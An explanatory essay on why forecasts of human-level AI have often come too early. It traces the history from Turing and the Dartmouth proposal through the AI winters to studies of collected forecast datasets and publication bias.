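# Why human-level AI has so often been forecast too soon: recognising intelligence without being able to define it

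## What is the claim, and how does the argument for it run?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people do by thinking. Since the 1950s, prominent researchers in the field have forecast a machine with the general abilities of a person, often within a few decades, and the early dates have passed without one. One of several explanations is that people can recognise intelligent behaviour when they see it, but nobody can say exactly what it consists of, so nobody can tell how much of it engineers still have to build.

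Anyone can tell at a glance that a shirt is well folded, but few people could write instructions that would let a machine fold any item in a heap of laundry. The task looks easier than it is because a person can follow short instructions, such as "lay the shirt face down, bring each side to the middle, and turn the hem up to the collar." A person already knows how to find the shirt in the heap, which part of it is the collar when it is crumpled, and what to do when one sleeve is inside out or the cloth has caught on a button. A machine without that knowledge needs instructions for each of these, and more for items with other shapes, such as fitted sheets.

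Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field, ran into the same trouble with toy blocks, which he describes in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. In the late 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted a robot with a mechanical hand and a television camera to build towers. It took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. Some programs found the edges of the blocks in the camera's picture, and others had to recognise the hand itself. When these didn't work well enough, the group added others that used touch to check that things were where they seemed to be. Even the rule against taking a block out of the tower to build the tower was a problem, though it is common sense to a person. Minsky wondered afterwards whether a thousand such skills would be enough to let a child fill a pail with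 sand.

### Human-level AI, and two ways of knowing intelligence

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the intellectual work a typical person can do. Forecasters define it in different ways, so a predicted date means little without the definition behind it. Roughly the same goal is now called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which has no agreed definition either. Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who has studied AI predictions, notes that plain "AI" used to mean a machine "capable of human-comparable cognitive performance" and recommends AGI as the less ambiguous modern term. AGI is less ambiguous, but "human-comparable" still leaves open which humans the machine must match, at which tasks, and how closely. A timeline forecast is a prediction of when human-level AI, or some named step towards it such as a computer chess champion, will exist.

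A definition based on intellectual work excludes folding laundry. Folding is still a useful example because it makes the gap between seeing something and putting it into words easy to feel. Anyone who says that folding a shirt takes no intelligence has already made a judgement about what intelligence includes, probably without noticing.

An intuitive account of intelligence is the everyday ability to judge an action intelligent without stating a rule for doing so. A formal account is a definition exact enough to compute or to score a machine against. For example, "beats the world champion under tournament rules" is exact enough, unlike "makes sensible conversation".

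Much of the field has openly worked from the intuitive account. In his essay *Logical vs. Analogical*, Minsky describes some researchers as wanting machines to do "the various sorts of things that people call intelligent". He defends this practice in *Intelligence*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, where he declines an imaginary critic's repeated demands for a precise definition. He uses the word for what people usually mean by it, the ability to solve hard problems, and thinks it better to explain how people use an old, vague word than to pretend that it names a definite thing. He then loosely defines intelligence as our name for whichever of our problem-solving processes we don't yet understand. If people use the word that way, no formal account can ever capture it, because they stop calling a process intelligence as soon as somebody explains it.

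### The argument in steps

The argument from this gap to the failed forecasts has five steps.

1. People recognise intelligent action when they see it.
2. They cannot define it exactly.
3. So they have no measure of the distance between present machines and a machine that has it.
4. So they judge the distance by impression.
5. The impression is too short, and the forecasts come out too early.

The first two premises are not very controversial. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, grants that there may be no academic consensus on what intelligence is, but insists that nobody doubts the existence or power of the thing to be explained. Researchers have proposed exact definitions, but the argument requires only that none of them captures what people recognise as intelligence.

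Minsky's 1982 essay *Why People Think Computers Can't* gives the clearest statement of the missing measure. Writing about creativity, he argues that until we have some good ideas about how ordinary people write ordinary symphonies, we have "no way to guess" how difficult it might be to compose a great one. The same applies to intelligence in general. Without a definition of it, researchers can list what they have achieved but can't tell how much remains to be done. Nearly forty years later, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) still listed how to assess progress towards human-level AI as an open question.

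However, "define" can have two meanings in this argument. It can mean saying what would count as success or saying how success comes about, and only the second bears directly on how far off success is. Mathematicians can state precisely what would count as a proof of an open conjecture and still have no idea when anyone will find one. A formal account of intelligence that only scored machines might leave forecasters in the same position. Minsky's remark about symphonies uses the second meaning, since it concerns how people do the thing. So the argument is strongest if "cannot define" means "cannot say how it works", and weaker the more it relies on the lack of a dictionary entry or an agreed test.

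Even knowing how a technology works doesn't settle when it will arrive. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that being the first to see that a technology is possible does not tell anyone when it will arrive. Its example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who correctly foresaw nuclear chain reactions. A good account of intelligence would presumably narrow the range of sensible forecasts, but it wouldn't give a date.

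The histories make it at least plausible that early researchers fell back on impression. In a study of past AI forecasts, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes one historian's report that the earliest researchers asked how a machine could think like a human if nobody knew how humans think. According to the report, this seemed a minor problem at first, and most of them expected to overcome it within years. If that is right, they knew they didn't understand human thinking, but they couldn't tell how much they were missing and underestimated it.

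### Unreliable forecasts and early forecasts

The last step of the argument depends on an assumption left unstated. Not knowing how far away something is makes bad guesses likely, but those guesses could be too long as easily as too short. People who tell the story of AI's failed promises tend to conflate the weak claim, that the gap between recognising intelligence and defining it makes timeline forecasts unreliable, with the strong claim that the gap makes them too early.

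The work remaining between present machines and human-level AI has a part that forecasters can see, *V*, and a part that they cannot, *H*. If research gets through *r* units of work a year, the true wait is (*V* + *H*)/*r* years. A forecaster has to guess *H*. If the guess is *h*, the predicted wait is (*V* + *h*)/*r* years, which is too short by (*H* − *h*)/*r* years.

In an invented example, *V* is 20, *H* is 60 and *r* is 2, so the true wait is 40 years. If forecasters know that something is hidden and their guesses at it spread evenly from 0 to 120, their forecasts run from 10 years to 70 and average 40. Any single forecast is nearly worthless, but the group is not early on average. If the hidden work instead feels like no work at all, every forecaster sets *h* at zero and forecasts 10 years, which is 30 years too early. An outsider might easily mistake their agreement for a sign that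 they know something.

So the strong claim also needs the premise that people treat the part of intelligence they cannot see as small or nonexistent. This is a claim about psychology, and it doesn't follow from the lack of a definition, because people can know that they lack one. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", seems to have known he lacked one by the late 1970s. Muehlhauser cites a 1978 article that reports McCarthy's estimate that domestic robots were five to 500 years away. If the weak claim is right, forecasts should have wide ranges like this one, which can't be called too early.

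Most support for the extra premise comes from people who have thought about why easy things seem easy. Minsky summed up the block-building years by saying that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". If that is true, the tasks that feel easiest involve a lot of mental work we don't notice, and a forecaster who judges by that feeling will leave out most of it. The same idea underlies Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find effortless, such as walking, have often been harder for machines than tasks people find hard, such as chess.

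But two further conditions have to hold, and neither is obvious. First, a machine must have to do the hidden work too. It might instead reach the same result by another route, or pick up the skill without anyone spelling it out. Since about 2010 the dominant method has been deep learning, in which engineers train many-layered networks on data instead of writing the rules by hand. For a machine built this way, the length of the instructions nobody could write is a poor guide to the years of work remaining. Second, the forecaster must not underestimate the speed of research, *r*, by enough to offset underestimating the work. A forecaster may underestimate both, and the errors can then cancel or even make the forecast too late. *If Anyone Builds It* maintains that experts keep being surprised by how fast AI progresses, and warns that not knowing when it will come is different from knowing it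 is far off.

The same ignorance can also make people far too pessimistic. In 1982 Minsky was writing mainly against people who thought computers would never think. He observed that those who took thinking to be mostly logic expected machines to manage it soon, because logic was easy to program. On the same view, he noted, intuition, metaphor and reasoning by analogy should be much harder, perhaps impossible. But his student T. G. Evans had finished a program in 1964 that reasoned by analogy about geometric figures. Minsky thought the doubters could not explain how a person or machine might reason that way, and had mistaken their own failure to explain it for a limit on computers. In the arithmetic, the optimist sets *h* to zero and this kind of sceptic sets it to infinity, both without measuring it.

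More moderate sceptics also have no way to measure how far away AGI is. The roboticist Rodney Brooks believes that AGI is possible in principle but that we are "far, far further away" from understanding how to build it than many pundits say. He may well be right, but his judgement still rests on an impression of the distance, even if it is better informed than most. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* accordingly describes both the over-optimism of the field's founders and what it calls a counter-myth, the claim that we know superhuman AI won't arrive this century.

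Someone who accepts only the weak claim should widen the range around any forecast without changing its central estimate, while someone who accepts the strong claim should also move that estimate later. Muehlhauser reports having encountered the latter advice, on the grounds that the field has repeatedly over-hyped itself and today's projections are therefore probably over-optimistic too.

The writers most associated with the argument don't all defend the same version of it. Minsky argued for something close to the weak claim, with errors in both directions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Mitchell quotes, accused researchers of assuming that they were moving slowly along a continuum that ended in AI, so that any improvement counted as progress. Mitchell herself comes closer to the strong claim. She blames the field's cycles of optimism and disappointment partly on how poorly we understand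 the complexity of intelligence. Yudkowsky states the extra premise most directly. He thinks AI's embarrassments come less from the difficulty of the problem than from how easily people come to believe they understand it.

That leaves two questions to test. The first is whether forecasts of human-level AI really have tended to be too early. Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973 and finds that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known predictions from those years. A collection of famous failures may also show little more than which forecasts people enjoy quoting. If forecasts were too late about as often as they were too early, the strong claim would have nothing to explain. The second question is whether the gap between recognising intelligence and defining it explains why forecasts have been too early, if they have. A researcher with a perfect definition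 might still promise too much in order to win a grant.

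## What did AI researchers predict, and what followed?

Several founders of AI expected human-level AI, or something beyond it, well before 2000. However, people who quote the famous forecasts tend to leave out a condition or a neighbouring sentence, which makes some of them sound less careful than they were. The supposed author of one forecast denied making it.

### Turing's two dates

The British mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest forecasts with a date. Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning.

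Turing based his storage figure of about 10⁹ binary digits on estimates that the brain holds between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵. He favoured the low end and thought that only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be thrown away. The arithmetic is right (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion), but it measures the work by the length of the program and assumes that the sixty people know what to write.

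Turing wanted a quicker method, so he suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. If he was right, the hidden work in the previous section's arithmetic would be close to zero. But he called his beliefs conjectures and admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for them.

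Turing also gave a much later date for a harder test. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that in a 1952 radio discussion he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, which means 2052 at the earliest. People who cite Turing as expecting a fully convincing machine by 2000 confuse the two tests. In the same broadcast, he declined to define thinking and doubted that anyone needed to agree on a definition.

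### The Dartmouth conjecture

The project that gave the field its name started from the opposite view of definitions. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months studying the subject at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough to make a machine simulate it. In this report's terms, they assumed that a formal account of intelligence exists and would be detailed enough to build from.

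The conjecture has no date attached. For the summer itself, the four expected a significant advance on one or more of several problems, including using language, forming concepts and getting machines to improve themselves. They suggested that creative thinking is competent thinking with some guided randomness added, an idea they called attractive but clearly incomplete. They also suggested that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but conceded that nobody had formulated this very precisely or worked out examples. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of existing computers, more than any lack of capacity in the computers.

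Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat the proposal as a prediction and think it would have looked good in 1955. The proposers had a record of making simple models of complicated problems and then improving the models, and some had built working computers. Computers could already do calculations that took great skill in a person, and nobody had much reason to suspect that ordinary English would be harder. The one warning sign was that the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine was also assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

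Armstrong and colleagues conclude that predictions this plausible have rarely been so wrong. That is a little harsh, since the proposers promised only progress on at least one problem. But they seem to have privately hoped for more. Muehlhauser cites a 2006 remark by McCarthy that the workshop fell short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than they had thought. Muehlhauser also cites a 1988 claim by the roboticist Hans Moravec that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years.

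### The perceptron and the newspapers

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt announced the perceptron, a network of simple artificial neurons that learned from its mistakes instead of following rules written by a programmer. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) reports that a room-sized IBM computer took 50 attempts to learn to tell left-hand punch cards from right-hand ones. The New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" on 13 July that year, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

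In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) blamed the press for the trouble that followed. He compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster designed by the Navy. He insisted that a perceptron was primarily a model of the brain, for working out how natural intelligence arises, and that he was not mainly interested in inventing AI devices.

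Rosenblatt's own writing from the summer of 1958 makes it hard to blame the reporters entirely. In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) told readers that they were about to witness the birth of a machine that could perceive, recognise and identify its surroundings without any human training or control. Reporters may have added the talk of a monster, but he had made the underlying claim himself. His claim also shows how the word "recognise" can make a result sound bigger than it is. Sorting punch cards is recognition in a sense, but it is far less than recognising one's surroundings, as animals do constantly.

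### Simon's forecasts in full

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had better grounds for optimism than most. Toosi and colleagues recount that, soon after the Dartmouth summer, a program he wrote with Allen Newell proved 38 of the 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the standard work on the logical foundations of mathematics. One of the program's proofs was shorter than the one in the book.

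In a 1957 talk, Simon said there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He gave no date for this, but in the same talk he said that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship and write music that critics would accept as having aesthetic value. Muehlhauser infers that Simon was thinking of the next few decades for the broader forecast.

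Simon's best-known prediction came in 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". People seldom quote his accompanying discussion of the jobs that humans would keep. He argued that comparative advantage would determine how work was divided between people and machines. For example, if a machine did accounts a hundred times as cheaply as a clerk but dug ditches only twice as cheaply as a labourer, and there weren't enough machines for both, it would pay to use the machines for the accounts and leave the digging to people. Simon expected people to keep work that required flexibility in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, as well as some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

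Muehlhauser takes this passage as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI at all, but it seems to soften the forecast less than that. Comparative advantage determines who does a job when both people and machines can do it, so it doesn't change Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do by 1980, which was wrong. Simon did see in 1960 that rough physical work would be among the last things worth handing to a machine. He was roughly right about the order in which machines would take on tasks, even though his date was badly wrong, which suggests that a person can know which tasks are harder for machines without knowing how much harder.

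### A forecast that kept moving

I. J. Good, a mathematician and codebreaker, was unusual among early forecasters because he returned to the question several times and gave his answers as ranges. Muehlhauser tracked down the original forecasts.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989), if within a century |
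| 1962 | A machine able to design better machines, setting off an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent" machine, far beyond any person at every intellectual activity | More likely than not before 2001 |
| 1970 | The same | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good's central date moved sixteen years later, so by his own estimates the goal was about eight years further away in 1970 than it had been in 1962. The two milestones differ slightly, so the dates are not exactly comparable.

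In 1962 Good pointed out that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He therefore thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a baby's would then take many times the expense, and matching Newton's only a small percentage more. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Unlike most of his contemporaries, he placed most of the difficulty in abilities that people share with lizards, but he still allowed only sixteen years for all the work.

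### The people who doubted it

Shannon had put his name to the Dartmouth conjecture, but by 1961 he was describing the difficulty with it. In a panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, he granted that a computer could in principle imitate the brain if the brain is a machine. But he said this would require describing the brain exactly and in full detail, and "this we cannot do". He observed that computers did long calculations easily but had great difficulty with pattern recognition, judgment and insight. He thought the harder problems might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job, and that such a machine might be very difficult to invent.

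He was the most cautious of the founders and gave no date for human-level AI. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Yet he thought that people who forecast technology were usually too conservative, because they extend the past in a straight line while science tends to grow exponentially.

At the same panel, Minsky said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could match a person in fairly broad areas. He was also willing to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. Neither Minsky nor McCarthy convinced John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs and had opened by admitting that he was no expert on computers. Pierce called these "nice bets" and asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

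J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, was also cautious. In 1960 he reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. That left about fifteen years for people and computers to work as partners, though he added that it might be ten or 500. Muehlhauser finds that the great majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level AI would come. Optimists presumably had more reason than doubters to write down their expectations, so the famous forecasts may represent the field's boldest members better than its typical ones.

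### What Minsky wrote, and what *Life* printed

In 1961, aged 33, Minsky wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he expected this to happen by the 1990s.

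The more famous quotation comes from a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting that in "three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, one that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied saying this. Muehlhauser cites two historians who report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal at the time, and an interview published in 1997 in which Minsky called the quotation made up.

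There are other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described a machine that could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to one historian, the real one could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who spent a lot of time with Darrach recalled that the laboratory was changing computers during his visit, so nobody demonstrated anything for him.

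Minsky's account of what he did believe in 1970 is harder to check. He remembered sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. The earliest he found of McCarthy giving anything like it dates from 1977, when McCarthy said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", in that order. Both records come from after the early hopes had failed. The *Life* quotation is poor evidence, but even without it Minsky was not a cautious forecaster, because the 1967 passage is his own.

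### How the first wave ended

Machine translation was the first field to lose its funding. In 1966 an advisory committee to the US government found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one. The government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whom Muehlhauser quotes. In 1963 Shannon had written that computers could produce rough translations by working on grammar, but that they would need at least some primitive notion of what the text meant to produce first-rate ones, and that this step would be formidable.

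Neural networks fell out of favour next, or perhaps at the same time. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book of proofs about what simple perceptrons cannot do. The best-known case concerns a single-layer perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold, *t*. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output yes when exactly one of them is 1.

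- With both inputs at 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* cannot be negative.
- Each input alone must produce a yes, so each weight is greater than *t*.
- The two weights together are therefore greater than 2*t*, which is at least as large as *t*.
- So the perceptron answers yes when both inputs are 1, and it should answer no.

Training cannot overcome this limit, but adding another layer to the network can. Toosi and colleagues point out that the result was never a general criticism of neural networks, but it still contributed to funding cuts. The book may have completed a decline already under way, since Olazaran (1993), a history of the controversy, dates the near-abandonment of neural networks to the second half of the 1960s.

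James Lighthill's 1973 report had the widest effect. The British government used it as the basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities. In the United States, the Mansfield Amendment required the defence research agency DARPA to fund work with a military mission instead of more basic research, and researchers now had to say what they would deliver and when.

A technical disappointment lay behind these decisions. Many early programs solved problems by searching through combinations of steps, which works well on small examples. With ten choices at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences, and a fifteen-step problem has 1,000 trillion. Toosi and colleagues write that researchers commonly expected faster computers and more memory to make methods that worked on toy problems work on real ones. But with ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand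 times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Danny Hillis, later a well-known computer designer, visited the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974 and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. A few years later, as a graduate student there, he found that the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that".

Hillis's memory of a thriving laboratory in 1974 doesn't fit well with an AI winter that began in 1973, but historians disagree about when the winter began. Toosi and colleagues date the major funding cuts from the late 1960s and say the winter lasted until the 1980s. Other historians date its start to 1973. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", arguing that the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Part of the disagreement is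 about what to count. A researcher who worked on neural networks or translation, or at a British university, had a few bad years that someone building practical systems in California might have avoided.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, suggest thinking of AI's history as many overlapping cycles, one for each technique. They rescaled sixteen published illustrations of AI's summers and winters to a range of −10 to +10. The illustrations usually show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, although Toosi and colleagues end the second winter in the mid-1990s. Averaging such drawings shows what people believe about the field's ups and downs, which may not match the changes in budgets or results.

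### Expert systems and the warning of 1984

The next boom came from the narrower goal of building expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge in the form of rules. Engineers collect these rules, typically of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", by interviewing the specialist. MYCIN, an early expert system, used about 600 rules to identify the bacteria behind blood infections. Toosi and colleagues report that it matched human experts and did significantly better than junior doctors.

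The commercial breakthrough was R1, which configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker. Russell and Norvig estimate that by 1986 it was saving the company $40 million a year. Toosi and colleagues describe the same $40 million as added revenue over nearly four years, so the figure is uncertain. By 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems in use, and the chemical company DuPont had 100, with 500 more in development. The whole industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

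In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Toosi and colleagues put its cost at more than $1.3 billion. The United States responded by forming a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

Researchers who remembered the 1960s were uneasy, and in 1984 a panel of senior AI scientists met to discuss their concerns. The moderator, Drew McDermott, warned that expectations were perhaps too high and might end in disaster. He urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter". The phrase seems to have come from this panel, close to the height of the boom.

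The winter came anyway. Expert systems were brittle, meaning they worked on the cases their rules covered but could fail badly on cases just outside them. A specialist facing an unusual case can draw on general knowledge of the world, but a rule-based program has only the knowledge somebody thought to include, and the interviews could capture only what specialists could put into words. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen name the difficulty of acquiring and representing knowledge as a main reason for the decline. Many companies could not keep their promises, and the market for the specialised computers that ran the programs shrank. The field's reputation suffered so much that some researchers began calling their work "informatics" or "analytics".

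Muehlhauser thinks the AI hype of the 1980s was about profitable programs for narrow jobs. People often count it as the second time researchers promised a thinking machine and failed to deliver one, which he considers mostly a mistake, although he calls the evidence mixed. A collection of published forecasts that he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on extrapolating the growth of computer power and had little to do with expert systems.

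If he is right, the two winters do not count equally against forecasts of human-level AI. In the 1960s several leading researchers expected a machine with general intelligence too soon. In the 1980s companies and governments mostly overestimated a product. The second failure is some evidence that people judge a technology badly from its early successes, but it isn't another failed forecast of human-level AI.

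### The present wave

The current AI boom uses neural networks, an approach that researchers had nearly abandoned in the 1960s. During the second AI winter, many groups took up backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. The limit that Minsky and Papert had proved for single-layer networks does not apply to these. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen attribute the "unprecedented summer" of the 2020s to deeper multilayer networks, training data from the web, and chips that do many calculations at once. People who dismissed neural networks after 1969 were therefore too pessimistic. Rosenblatt was right in 1958 that learning machines were promising, but he expected success far too soon.

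The products differ from those of earlier waves too. In 1963 Shannon described most AI work as experimental, with little practical application. Much of the money came from governments, which could withdraw it after one bad report. Expert systems earned or saved money, but engineers had to write a new set of rules for each job. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from a vast body of text and can then write, translate, answer questions and program. Companies can sell the same model for many purposes without having to find a specialist to interview for each one.

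Commercial success doesn't make sellers' forecasts reliable. One example is software agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf with some independence. In 1996 the agent researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that an information-based company that failed to invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later he and a co-author wrote that expectations had been too high. In December 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, predicted that ordinary business applications would probably "collapse" in the era of agents, because AI would take over their logic. Microsoft sells both agents and business applications, and he said that it was already winning customers this way. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen compare these statements but do not conclude that Nadella is wrong. They note that neural networks also went through several cycles of hype before their breakthrough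 in the 2010s.

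## How often have forecasts been wrong, and in which direction?

The forecasts of Simon, Good and Minsky are famous because they failed, so they can't show how often forecasters are wrong. Measuring that requires collecting forecasts whether or not they failed. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to do this by searching the literature since 1950, and found 257 predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a person's.

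### The 95 dated forecasts

Armstrong reduced each forecast to one year. For a range he took the midpoint, and for a forecast with probabilities attached he took the year with a 50 per cent chance. If a source reported several experts' forecasts, he took the median. If a forecast gave a date only for AI slightly below human level or for superintelligent AI, he used that date without adjusting it, because the list had about as many of one as of the other. He had to judge whether a phrase like "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

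These rules are sensible, but they misrepresent cautious forecasts. They would turn McCarthy's 1977 estimate of five to 500 years into a forecast for 2229, although he presumably meant that he didn't know when it would happen.

Of the 95 forecasts, 62 came from people with relevant expertise and 33 from others, such as journalists and amateurs. The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast was that human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounts for 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39 per cent). Armstrong and Sotala saw almost no difference between the two groups and suspected that both were guessing in the same way.

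One cynical explanation for the popularity of twenty-year forecasts is that twenty years is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check the forecast during the forecaster's career. Another, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and the predicted date fell within five years of the expected death in only 12 of them (22 per cent). About 17 per cent would have done so by chance if the dates had been scattered evenly over the thirty years on either side of the expected death, so this collection gives the law very little support.

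By 2012, 15 of the forecasts had failed, most of them made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how many years away these failed forecasts had put human-level AI and found an "uncanny similarity" with the rest. They concluded that recent forecasts may well contain the same errors, and that everyone should be much less certain about any date.

### Only early forecasts have had time to fail

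The advice to be less certain is sound, but the failed forecasts are weak evidence about whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late. Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of it can only be proved wrong by its date passing, so all 15 failures were bound to be too early. Years picked at random between 1950 and 2100 would have produced the same kind of record by 2012, with some proved too early, none proved too late, and the rest still open.

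The similarity between old and new forecasts doesn't prove much either. Someone who predicts every year that human-level AI is twenty years away will probably be right eventually, without deserving much credit for it. That forecast was wrong in 1960, but in 2012 it meant 2032, which no longer looks unreasonable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now put their central estimates in the 2030s.

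The evidence against the earliest forecasters is stronger, because all their dates have passed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a re-analysis by a research group that studies AI forecasts, includes six predictions from before 1980. The median prediction in the whole collection was 30 years ahead, and all six were shorter. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, all six would fall below it by chance 1.6 per cent of the time (½⁶). This calculation treats the six as independent, but some of the forecasters worked together and shared their hopes, so their agreement may reflect one or two mistakes rather than six.

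### Who got into the collection

AI Impacts also removed duplicates from the collection, along with survey results entered as if they were one person's opinion, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It added a few forecasts that the original search had missed, and ended up with 65.

AI Impacts and Armstrong also interpreted the forecasts differently. Under Armstrong's rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded as fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the date by which a person had implied that AI was more likely than not. The median was 2037 by this measure and 2030 by Armstrong's, a small difference compared with how widely the forecasts varied.

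Two of the earlier findings still held. Forecasters' ages had almost no relation to the wait they predicted (a correlation of −0.017), which is further evidence against the Maes-Garreau law. The predicted wait was also about the same in forecasts made before and after 2000, but most of the forecasts in the collection were made within twenty years of each other, so the comparison covers less history than it seems to.

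AI Impacts found that, among forecasts of human-level AI made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. There were only 13 forecasts in one group and 16 in the other. Still, people who choose to work on AGI presumably do so partly because they think it is achievable, so their optimism may have led them into the field rather than come from their expertise.

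A forecast also has to be published before anyone can collect it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are more likely to get into print. People who expect AI in ten years have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in a hundred, and publishers have more reason to print what they write. A book's topic can also exclude later dates. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may not, so a researcher who reads all ten may find only the early dates.

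Someone compiling forecasts can introduce the same bias by accident. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. MIRI's collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

To estimate the size of the bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, since answering a survey takes little effort and usually brings no publicity. The surveys gave later dates in about half the comparisons, and the differences ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later. AI Impacts very roughly estimates the overall effect at less than a decade. If that is about right, publication bias makes the record look somewhat more optimistic than the field was, but it can't explain an error as large as Simon's, since his date of 1980 passed 46 years ago.

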